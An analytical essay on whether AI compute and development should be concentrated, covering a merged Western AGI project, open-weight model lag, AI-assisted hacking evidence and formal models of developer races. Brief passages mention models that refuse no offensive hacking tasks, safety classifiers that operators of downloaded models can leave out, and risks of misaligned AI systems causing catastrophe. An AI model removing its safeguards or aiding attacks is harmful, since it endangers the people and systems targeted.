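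The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American compute could lengthen the country's lead, which would give the project more time to pause when its systems became dangerous. But a merged project might be bureaucratic and less inventive. China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one, perhaps by blockading Taiwan. And if the government had created the project to beat China, it might find a pause politically difficult.

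A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money and government help to defend them. It would also be a more tempting target, so foreign spies might attack it sooner and harder. Hadshar and Davidson thought a merger would make theft harder but could not tell whether it would make theft less likely.

They were more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would take over its rivals' resources and have less reason to sell its best systems. It would also be closer to the government, since a president can give more attention to one project than to several. The government could limit the project to training and safety-testing models, and require it to share them with companies that adapt and sell them. But the government could later drop that rule, whereas a company with competitors has to sell its models to survive.

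Hadshar and Davidson found it "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad. Their best guess was that it would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent and acknowledged that many people put it higher. They also thought they could be wrong if the government could secure one project but not several, or if regulation failed to restrain the race between companies. They thought how well a project was designed mattered more than whether there was one or several.

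The most serious challenge to *Should there be just one western AGI project?* came from a reader of the version posted on the forum LessWrong. The reader compared building AGI to drawing balls from an urn, some aligned and others misaligned, so that every extra project means more draws. This resembles the earlier point that a larger group is more likely to include someone who makes a mistake. But the reader added that good draws could not make up for a bad one, because destroying humanity is easier than protecting it. People die easily, threats often work, and technologies such as engineered pandemics seem to favour the attacker.

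If each project has a 10 per cent chance of building a misaligned system and one such system is enough for a catastrophe, moving from one project to five raises the risk from 10 to 41 per cent. If a majority of aligned systems can contain the rest, a catastrophe requires at least three failures out of five, and the risk falls to under 1 per cent. The case for several projects therefore depends heavily on whether aligned systems can stop misaligned ones.

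Davidson replied that one responsible developer could help everyone, by sharing an alignment method or by showing that ordinary training produces power-seeking AI. The reader doubted that companies would give such valuable knowledge to competitors. Davidson expected the good developer's influence to matter more for the next few years, but accepted that this could easily reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. Later in the thread, he wrote that he had become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six. On that estimate, both a merger and a large increase in the number of leading developers would probably be mistakes.

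Another commenter argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. In an example from the thread, a thief has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the model from a single project. If there are three projects and the thief spends less effort on each, the chance falls to 33 per cent per project, but the chance of at least one theft rises to 70 per cent. One reply was that whether several projects are less secure than one matters less than whether each is secure enough, and that the American government could probably provide strong security for two to five.

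Forethought's later note, *AGI and World Government* (2026), raises a similar concern but favours a different arrangement. If AI begins to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI might become powerful enough to govern the world. A private company is the least likely to gain that much power, because its government can watch it and take it over. But a company's rules are not designed for political power, and its chief executive might outwit the board. The note therefore prefers a project run jointly by several democracies, under temporary rules that they would have to renegotiate.

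The note claims only that this danger makes such a project more attractive, not that it would be best overall. It also shows why counting projects is a poor way to measure concentration, because several governments could share control of one project, while five American companies could all end up under one president's control.

### A commons, competition law or open weights

Critics of concentration propose different remedies. Konwinski takes the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and rejects "openness at all costs". He wants a *research commons*, a shared institution that would give scientists large amounts of compute and access to leading models without requiring them to join a private developer. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He argues that medicine and aviation became safer because talented people could openly challenge assumptions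 and find mistakes.

Konwinski's main precedent is the internet, which grew quickly because engineers kept its basic protocols open to everyone. But sharing a protocol costs almost nothing, while each experiment in the commons would use up compute. Even with $1 billion a year, the commons could rent only a small fraction of the compute OpenAI uses. Konwinski accepts that it could not match the largest developers' budgets, but hopes scarcity will push it towards ideas they have overlooked. The commons would create more experts able to expose a developer's mistakes, but it would not reduce that developer's power.

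Competition law could reduce some of this concentration. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* favours *structural separation*, which stops a company from owning several stages of a supply chain. Regulators might bar cloud companies from the market for AI models, force large technology companies to sell their cloud businesses, or ban chip designers from investing in AI developers.

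The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that cloud owners would profit whichever developer won. Microsoft, for instance, was entitled to 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue. Scarce compute would let cloud owners charge more, and more efficient models would increase demand for their services. Even CoreWeave, supposedly a competitor to cloud owners such as Microsoft, depended almost entirely on them as customers.

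In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject much of the case for intervention. They argue that training the best model is very expensive but training an equally good one six months later is cheap, so competitors keep catching up. They also think user data matters much less than it once did, because developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems whose answers can be checked. If market power did appear, they would leave it alone for now, since the hope of temporary profits encourages innovation.

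They also point out that the remedies proposed by Narechania and Sitaraman, among others, conflict with each other. Regulating AI companies like public utilities means accepting that one firm may dominate and controlling its prices and quality. Funding new competitors or building a public AI service is meant to prevent that dominance.

Goldstein and Salib disagree with the AI Now Institute less than it seems. They analyse only the market for models, and they accept that the markets for chips and cloud computing look considerably more concentrated. Even if they are right, much of the worry about political power remains. In one of their scenarios for 2045, competition holds four AI companies to a profit margin of 1 per cent, yet each takes in $10 trillion a year and they remain "immensely powerful".

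Breaking up large companies could also weaken some of their reasons for caution. A model developer split off from Google would have fewer assets to lose and would no longer get the full benefit of making its model safer.

Releasing a model's weights openly deals most directly with the problem of access, because the developer can't take back a file people have already downloaded. Independent researchers can also check the model for flaws and secret loyalties. But the largest institutions would still have far more compute to run it on. Open release doesn't prevent shared failures either, since thousands of products may use the same model and its developer can't make everyone who runs it install a correction.

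Hadshar and Davidson mention a narrower form of sharing. The government could require the leading developer to sell its competitors the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. This would limit the leader's advantage while keeping the parameters among companies that a regulator could watch.

### Misuse and institutional checks

Defenders of concentration reply that dispersing AI gives dangerous people access to it. Amodei says Anthropic uses a separate program, called a classifier, to block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. In some models, the classifier accounts for almost 5 per cent of the cost of inference. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave it out. Biological attacks are also hard to stop once they begin, because a disease spreads by itself while vaccines and treatment have to reach huge numbers of people.

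This is a good reason not to publish the parameters of a model that could help make such a weapon. It is a weaker argument against a research commons with controlled access, or against a handful of competing companies that all use classifiers. Having few companies also doesn't guarantee that they will all use classifiers. Amodei says some developers have none, and he fears that others will remove theirs to save money.

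The defenders can also point to outside checks on abuse of power. In a later essay, Amodei called for binding regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory technical testing of frontier models. Such tests could find dangerous faults before release, but they would do less to stop a developer from abusing a model that works as intended.

Other rules could limit what the owner does. In his January essay, Amodei suggested that companies publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of compute without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda. For autonomous weapons, he suggested that branches of government other than the executive might need a direct role in oversight. These measures would be of little use unless outsiders could check compliance, which would require access to records of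 how companies and governments use AI internally.

Hadshar and Davidson doubted that rules alone would restrain a very powerful project, and asked what would stop it from ignoring them. For now, governments can send in the police, and the cloud companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic could cut them off. Google doesn't rent its chips from another company, so it can't be cut off this way. If a government runs the project or depends on it for economic growth, officials may be reluctant to intervene, and the restraint would have to come from courts, legislators or staff who still have the power to refuse.

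## How long the compute advantage lasts, and which harms it limits

Scarce compute gives large institutions power they might abuse, but it may also protect the public from smaller groups. It can delay when a small group gets a dangerous capability, and it limits how many copies of the model the group can run after that. The protection depends on how long the delay lasts and how much harm a few copies can do.

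### How far behind open models are

A group that can't train a leading model can wait for someone to publish one as good. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best *closed* models, whose parameters their developers keep private. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, matched each open model with the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high on a general index of AI ability. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and by December its successor, Fable 5.2, led with 368.

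Measured this way, the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November and had reached 93 days by 3 December. Among the earlier launches Raschka lists, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released with Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, was 71 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when it came out in December 2026.

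Other general measures give similar figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete and finds that open models lag by about 4.4 months. The length of the tasks closed models can complete has been doubling every 5.5 months, so with this lag, closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can.

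These figures may be too low. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can't prepare a model for questions they have never seen, so the longer lag may be closer to what users would notice. Raschka notes that companies may also have reached a given score earlier with unreleased models. If so, a developer's lead over the public is longer than its customers' lead.

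Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. They used an index that combines many tests, so that they could compare models that had not all taken the same ones. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula behind it:

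predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch AI added 34 cybersecurity tests, estimated D and α for each test, and then found the value of C that best fitted each model's results on the cybersecurity tests alone.

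Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead gives open and closed models the same hacking exercises. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model released in February. On a simulated attack on a company's network, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI gave this second result less weight because it came from fewer exercises, and the simulated networks had nobody defending them.

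The lag has held since then. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that Moonshot's November release did about as well as a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. That lag of about five months is somewhat shorter than Dario Amodei's estimate in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, reported in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

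A lag of a few months can mean a wide gap in ability if the leaders have just made a sudden advance. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. Three months later, British and American government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Yet by Raschka's general measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its parameters came out.

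The largest open models also need data-centre chips, so a person with a single computer has to wait longer for a model they can run to match the best ones. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip performed as well as the best models from at most a year earlier.

### Advances that need large compute

Open models could fall further behind if progress came to depend on experiments that only the largest developers can afford. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, examined this by dividing improvements in training methods into two kinds. A *compute-independent* advance helps about as much in a small model as in a large one. A *compute-dependent* advance helps little at small scale, or even makes the model worse, and shows its value only with a lot of compute. They measured each advance by its *compute-equivalent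 gain*:

gain = compute needed with the old method ÷ compute needed for an equally good model with the new one

The largest gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The best earlier system for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, and the basic transformer matched it with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a gain of about 23-fold. For a larger pair of models, the gain was about 52-fold. But older designs can be more efficient than transformers at small scale, so a researcher with little compute might have tried the transformer and dropped it.

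Sanderson and colleagues then tested several methods on a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of about 3.5, while the compute-dependent ones helped little or made performance worse. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a co-author's account of the work, estimates that compute-dependent advances produced perhaps 99 per cent of the total gain from better methods. If that is right, it is a strong reason to expect the largest developers to keep their lead, but the estimate rests largely on one invention, because nearly all the compute-dependent advances the team found were the transformer and its derivatives. The study also left out reinforcement learning and extra computation at inference, which developers have relied on heavily since 2024.

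Tom Davidson, one of the Forethought researchers, objected that researchers can often predict from smaller experiments how a method will perform at scale. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading developer may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which most independent researchers can't get. But the group with $1 million could rent about 470 H100s for a month and run a few such experiments, though a leading developer can run them all year.

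Developers with limited compute have also made good use of compute-dependent methods. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million hours on faster chips for Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. At November 2026 prices for an H100, 2.8 million hours would cost about $8 million. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and the two companies trained on different data, so the elevenfold difference is only a rough guide to how much better DeepSeek's methods were. DeepSeek's chief executive said the company had enough money and its real problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips.

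Sanderson and colleagues concluded that limits on hardware may slow progress but can't stop it. The lag of open models since then fits that conclusion. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, yet open models were roughly three months behind in both late 2025 and late 2026. This is roughly what we would expect if a leader's lead in time over its rivals grows only with the logarithm of its budget.

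That could change if AI systems take over much of AI research. The developers running the most copies of these systems could then try the most ideas, and they would also have the compute to test the ones that work only at scale. Josephson expects the speed of such progress to depend on how easily AI systems can find compute-dependent advances, which are rare and hard to verify. If the systems find them easily, a lead of a few months could become a very large lead in ability.

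### Many copies or one

An organisation can have a model but lack the compute to run it at scale. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026, three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. It still planned to publish the parameters so that other organisations could run the model on their own machines.

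The number of copies matters a great deal for some harms, such as monitoring a whole country's private messages or using AI research to overtake every competitor. If every copy does the same amount of damage, the group with $1 million and 39 copies can do 1/22,500 as much as an operator with OpenAI's 2025 inference fleet.

Other harms occur if a single attempt succeeds. The chance that at least one of several independent attempts succeeds follows the same formula as the chance that at least one of several developers makes a mistake.

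| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 39 attempts | At least one success in 870,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0004% | 8% |

The small group is nearly as dangerous as the large operator when the model is good at the task, but far less dangerous when success is rare. Even then, a small group can make up for having fewer chips by taking longer. If each attempt takes a day, 39 copies can make about 14,000 attempts in a year, and at a success rate of 1 in 1,000, at least one would almost certainly succeed. In practice the chance would be lower, because copies of the same model tend to fail in the same way. The table suggests that, for this kind of harm, the quality of the models small groups can get matters more than the number of chips they can rent.

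Influence campaigns and fraud seem to be among the harms that grow with the number of copies, since more copies can write to more people, but they may still need very little compute. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) looked at past cases of disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and faked images. He listed the texts, images and recordings each campaign would have required, measured the compute a small model needed to produce each item, and varied the assumptions to get a range of estimates.

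Most of the campaigns could run on a single older data-centre chip or a powerful Apple computer. Ten of those older chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for every campaign, even at Puri's upper estimate. Some ordinary uses of AI that he measured, such as predicting protein structures and transcribing customers' calls, each took more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. A limit on compute strict enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop a great deal of legitimate work.

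Puri assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for these campaigns, though he accepted that nobody has fully shown this. He cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and as persuasive as many larger models. In two other experiments, people recognised faked images and faked speech only about 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. Small models are also improving quickly. Across more than 5,000 open models, Puri found that the size needed to average 35 per cent on a set of six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. Developers may have trained some of the models specifically for those tests, so their usefulness may have improved less than their scores.

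His simulation measures the cost of producing a campaign's material, but that cost may not be what limits the campaign's effect. A disinformation campaign also needs accounts that a social network won't delete and readers who pay attention. On a large network, the owner's greater compute may help it find the fake accounts, as Zuckerberg argued from Meta's experience. Greater compute would help less against a fraudster who phones one person with a cloned voice, because no platform is there to compare that call with thousands of others.

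### AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2026

Hacking is a good test of the compute argument because a single break-in can do serious damage, while a large campaign needs many copies of an AI model. It is also the danger with the largest amount of recent evidence.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but otherwise nothing new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

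Concentrating compute doesn't stop an attacker who buys resold access, because that attacker runs the model on a large institution's own hardware. The only protection is the operator's caution, meaning its willingness to check who its customers are and cut off those who attack others. With an open model, nobody can do this, and the safeguards trained into the model are weak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given. AISI likewise found that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of recent open models.

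The attacks are also cheap. In AISI's July tests, a full run of the simulated network attack cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got the least far. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open model produced working attacks on a web browser for roughly $1,000 each, so a group with $1 million could pay for about a thousand. At these prices, a shortage of chips is unlikely to stop an attacker.

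In October there was also a wave of newly disclosed flaws in widely used software, which some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But more disclosures do not necessarily mean more danger, since defenders also use AI to find and repair flaws. Lambert's best guess was that more people were now working behind the scenes to fix the internet's software, and he read reports of overstretched emergency responders as evidence that the system was working.

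The NCSC's account fits the idea that AI has so far increased the number of attacks more than their sophistication. That is probably better than the reverse, because known defences still work. But it also makes the attacks seen up to November a poor guide to what will happen when attackers have models as good as the ones that made the jump in April 2026. On AISI's evidence, the first open model of that quality was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters Moonshot published in November 2026.

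### Whether defenders have more compute

Zuckerberg expected defenders to come out ahead because they would run the same models on more compute. But the Center for a New American Security warned in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that many defenders may be unable to afford inference on frontier models. Schools, small hospitals and volunteers who maintain free software often can't pay for it, though large technology companies and government agencies can.

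Adding up the compute on each side can therefore be misleading. Suppose 1,000 small organisations can each spend $10,000 a year on AI for security, and an attacker has $1 million. Together the defenders outspend the attacker ten to one. But if the attacker concentrates on one of them, it can spend 100 times as much as its victim, and can pick whichever looks weakest.

Defenders can reduce this disadvantage by sharing the work. If a software company finds and repairs a flaw in its product, all of its customers benefit, including those who could never have paid for the search. Large companies with early access to the best closed models are well placed to do this, and AISI describes the period before open models catch up as time to prepare in this way. Sharing works less well for weaknesses specific to one organisation, such as an old machine that nobody has replaced.

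A repair also doesn't protect customers until they install it. Ament and colleagues tested attacks on flaws that the browser's developers had already repaired but whose fixes had not yet reached users. A defender with far more compute than the attacker can still lose in this situation, because the delay comes from distributing the repair, which more chips won't speed up.

Cheap models also help defenders with small budgets. AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and an equally capable closed model $15.17, on tasks that both could solve every time. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and its closed equivalent $12.50. An organisation that can't afford frontier models can use the same open models as its attackers to look for its own weaknesses. And if the NCSC is right that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all of the recent attacks, many organisations would gain more from installing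 updates promptly than from any AI model. Being unable to afford frontier models will matter more if attackers start to find flaws that only those models could have caught first.

### What scarce compute restrains

Concentrated compute limits harms that need very many copies of a model running at once. A small group that stole the world's best model still couldn't use it to watch a whole population, attack thousands of well-defended networks at the same time, or automate research on the scale of a leading developer. The limit is much weaker for a large company or a mid-sized state.

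The compute advantage doesn't limit harms for which small models are already good enough, such as much fraud, faked images, and disinformation on the scale of past campaigns. It also doesn't limit attacks through resold access, or anything the large institutions choose to do themselves.

Some harms fall between these because they need a very capable model but not many copies of it. Sophisticated hacking is one, and help with biological weapons is perhaps another. Scarce compute can only delay these harms. In cybersecurity, the delay has recently been about four to seven months for anyone who can rent a few data-centre chips. AISI warns against applying its cybersecurity results to other capabilities, but the delay in biology may be similar. According to The Next Web, the safety non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind two leading closed models on both biological tasks and hacking.

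The value of the delay depends on how quickly defenders can act. Six months is long enough for a software company with early access to a closed model to find and repair many of the flaws in its products. It is probably too short for a hospital to replace its old equipment, or for a government to prepare vaccines and protective gear against an engineered disease. When defenders need longer, a developer that keeps its model's parameters private delays the danger by only the few months until someone else publishes an equivalent model, unless every developer capable of making one also refrains from publishing it.

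## Whether fewer developers would race less

A developer that holds back a dangerous model may lose customers to rivals that don't. This can lead to a *race*, a competition in which being first is an advantage, so each developer gains by spending more on speed and less on safety. In most formal models of such races, risk falls when there are fewer developers. The size of the drop varies between models, and in several of them two developers are enough for a dangerous race.

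### Winning by cutting corners

Much of this work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* developers compete to build the first powerful AI. Each developer has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow development, so the developer with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

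In the model, a developer gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works and 0 after a disaster. The number *e*, for enmity, ranges from 0, when a developer doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when losing is as bad for it as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses a version of this model, suggests that a developer might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster if being first brings only a modest advantage, or if a disaster would threaten the wider economy.

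Suppose that nobody knows how capable any developer is, including itself. A developer that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now less safe, which costs it ε/*n* on average. The gain and the loss balance when

*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ ÷ (*en*)

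or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With more developers, each is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from its own lack of precautions. The chance of winning that it gains by dropping them stays the same.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a case where μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1.

| Developers | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
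|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this example, the risk also rises when developers know more about one another. If all capabilities are public, the most capable developer wins, but its lead, Δ, limits how safe it can be. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second developer must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It will hold back only if the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/*e*.

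With enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6. This makes precise the claim that a developer with a comfortable lead can be careful. Extra developers are dangerous when capabilities are public because they narrow the average gap between the best two, which is μ/(*n* + 1), or 0.67 with two developers in the example and 0.33 with five.

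Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, in which adding developers lowers the risk. It occurs when developers know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ at 10 instead of 2, going from two developers to five cuts the risk from 1.3 per cent to 0.5 per cent, because only a weak developer takes risks in this case and a weak developer rarely wins against four others.

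### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Precautions in that model make a developer fall behind in the race but use up no resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, instead has each developer divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In this model, when the same total resources are split among more developers, a larger share goes into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

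A fixed total is a reasonable assumption for compute over a year or two, while chip production is limited. It is less reasonable over longer periods, when a newcomer's money can pay for extra production.

The three economists also found that each developer expects to benefit from the arrival of AGI only if the number of developers is below a critical level. Above that level, developers expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works. A developer that leaves the race would still suffer from a catastrophe that another developer caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

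A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose a safe victory is worth 100 to a developer, a rival's safe victory is worth nothing, and a catastrophe costs it 100 whoever causes it. If the winner has a 20 per cent chance of causing one, each of *n* equal developers expects

80/*n* − 20

when AGI arrives. That is 20 with two developers, zero with four and −4 with five. All five would be better off if nobody built AGI. But one that dropped out while the other four carried on would expect −20, so none of them does. The example keeps the risk at 20 per cent, whereas in the economists' model it rises with the number of developers.

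A worse catastrophe doesn't change a developer's decision to stay in the race. If each developer would lose 200 instead of 100, racing against four others is worth −24 and dropping out is worth −40. The difference is 16, the same as before. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise finds that a shared loss from catastrophe cancels out when developers compare acting first with waiting. This seriously weakens the argument that large institutions will hold back because they have so much to lose. They might still spend more on safety while racing. The loss also cancels out only if a developer can't reduce the overall risk by leaving.

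Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving every developer more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical number of developers. With few developers, extra resources can make AGI safer. The example suggests this is because each developer compares winning immediately, which is worth 60 (an 80 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 100), with staying in the race, which is worth the expected payoff at the end, discounted for the wait.

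Suppose extra resources shorten the wait, so that developers value the final payoff at 80 per cent of its full amount instead of 50 per cent. With two developers, staying in the race becomes worth 16 instead of 10, so each has less to gain from winning immediately and can put a larger share of its resources into safety. With five developers, the expected final payoff is a loss, so a shorter wait lowers the value of staying in the race from −2 to −3.2 and gives each a stronger reason to hurry.

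Restricting compute could therefore increase the risk in an industry that is already concentrated. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them so that they can pursue both safety and progress. This is one of the best arguments for concentration, but it applies only below the critical number, which depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much developers fear one. Nobody has measured either well enough to say whether the number of developers today is above or below that threshold.

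### What a month of delay is worth

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantified the incentive to race. His model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but also means spending longer at each level.

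In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize, and those that arrive earlier are more likely to win it. Gan measures danger as *hazard*, the rate at which a catastrophe could strike. If hazard adds up to *H* over time, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a total of 0.01 means roughly a 1 per cent chance.

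Let *V* be the hazard that the industry avoids if every developer takes a month longer. A developer in a race will accept a month's delay only if

*V* > *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

| Symbol | Meaning | Value with three developers |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of developers | 3 |
| *r* | Monthly discount rate, the cost of receiving profits a month later | 0.25% |
| κ | Value of a head start: each month multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ | 0.075 |
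| π | The prize as a share of the industry's total value at the end | 0.5 |

The condition comes from comparing what one developer gains and loses by arriving a month earlier. With three equal developers, a month's head start raises a developer's chance of winning the prize by about 1.7 percentage points (0.075 × ⅓ × ⅔). Gan assumes that the prize is worth 1.5 times each developer's expected payoff, so the higher chance adds 2.5 per cent to that payoff. Getting the profits a month sooner adds another 0.25 per cent, for a total gain of 2.75 per cent.

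Its own work accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard, so hurrying by a month adds *V*/3. It will slow down only if *V*/3 is more than 2.75 per cent, so *V* must be above about 8.3 per cent. The formula gives the same answer, since 0.75 per cent (3 × 0.25 per cent) plus 7.5 per cent (0.075 × 2 × 0.5) is 8.25 per cent.

Under a common rule, all the developers slow down together, so nobody's chance of winning the prize changes, and the industry counts the whole of *V*. The only cost is that profit arrives later, so a month's delay is worthwhile if *V* is above 0.25 per cent. A developer in a three-way race therefore requires 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as the developers would require if they decided jointly.

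| Case | Least *V* that justifies a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule, three developers | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Race, two developers | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Race, three developers | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race, four developers | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Race, five developers | 12.5% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

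The row for a three-way race is mostly assumptions. Gan took the 75 per cent risk and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and chose κ to produce that result. His model therefore shows only how the risk would change with different rules or numbers of developers if those assumptions were right, not how dangerous AI is or how fast developers will race.

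On those assumptions, going from three developers to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, and going from two to one would lower it by another 47. A single developer would accept delay when *V* > *r*, the same condition as under a common rule. Most of the safety benefit therefore requires either a monopoly, with its political dangers, or a rule that binds everyone.

The rule that gets the risk down to 6 per cent would nearly stop capability research, allowing it only 0.06 per cent of compute. If governments or developers would accept no more than a year's delay, the best common rule leaves a risk of 47 per cent, only slightly lower than in a race between two developers.

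Gan also asked how much of the problem comes from the prize and how much from each developer ignoring most of the shared hazard. If arriving early no longer improved a developer's chance of winning the prize, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 per cent. If developers still competed for the prize but each counted all the hazard from its own research, as perfect liability would make them do, the risk would fall only to 33 per cent. When the starting risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, the ignored hazard accounts for more than half of the problem on average.

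Spending more on safety doesn't fully make up for racing either. If every developer raises its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, they all race faster in response, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent. Gan therefore expects that the safety accord signed at the White House in September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, may lower the risk but won't slow the race.

### When one developer slows down alone

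A developer that cares about safety could slow down without waiting for the others. In Gan's three-way race, if one developer cuts its research to the level the common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of compute. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That drop is 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

The number of developers affects how rivals respond. By Gan's formula, when one of *N* equal developers slows down slightly, the others slow down too if

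value of the prize ÷ value of each developer's existing business > *N*(*N* − 2)

With two developers the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, which is the ratio Gan assumed, so rivals don't respond to a small change. With four it is 8 and with five it is 15. At Gan's ratio, rivals in a larger industry would have reason to speed up if they weren't already going as fast as they could.

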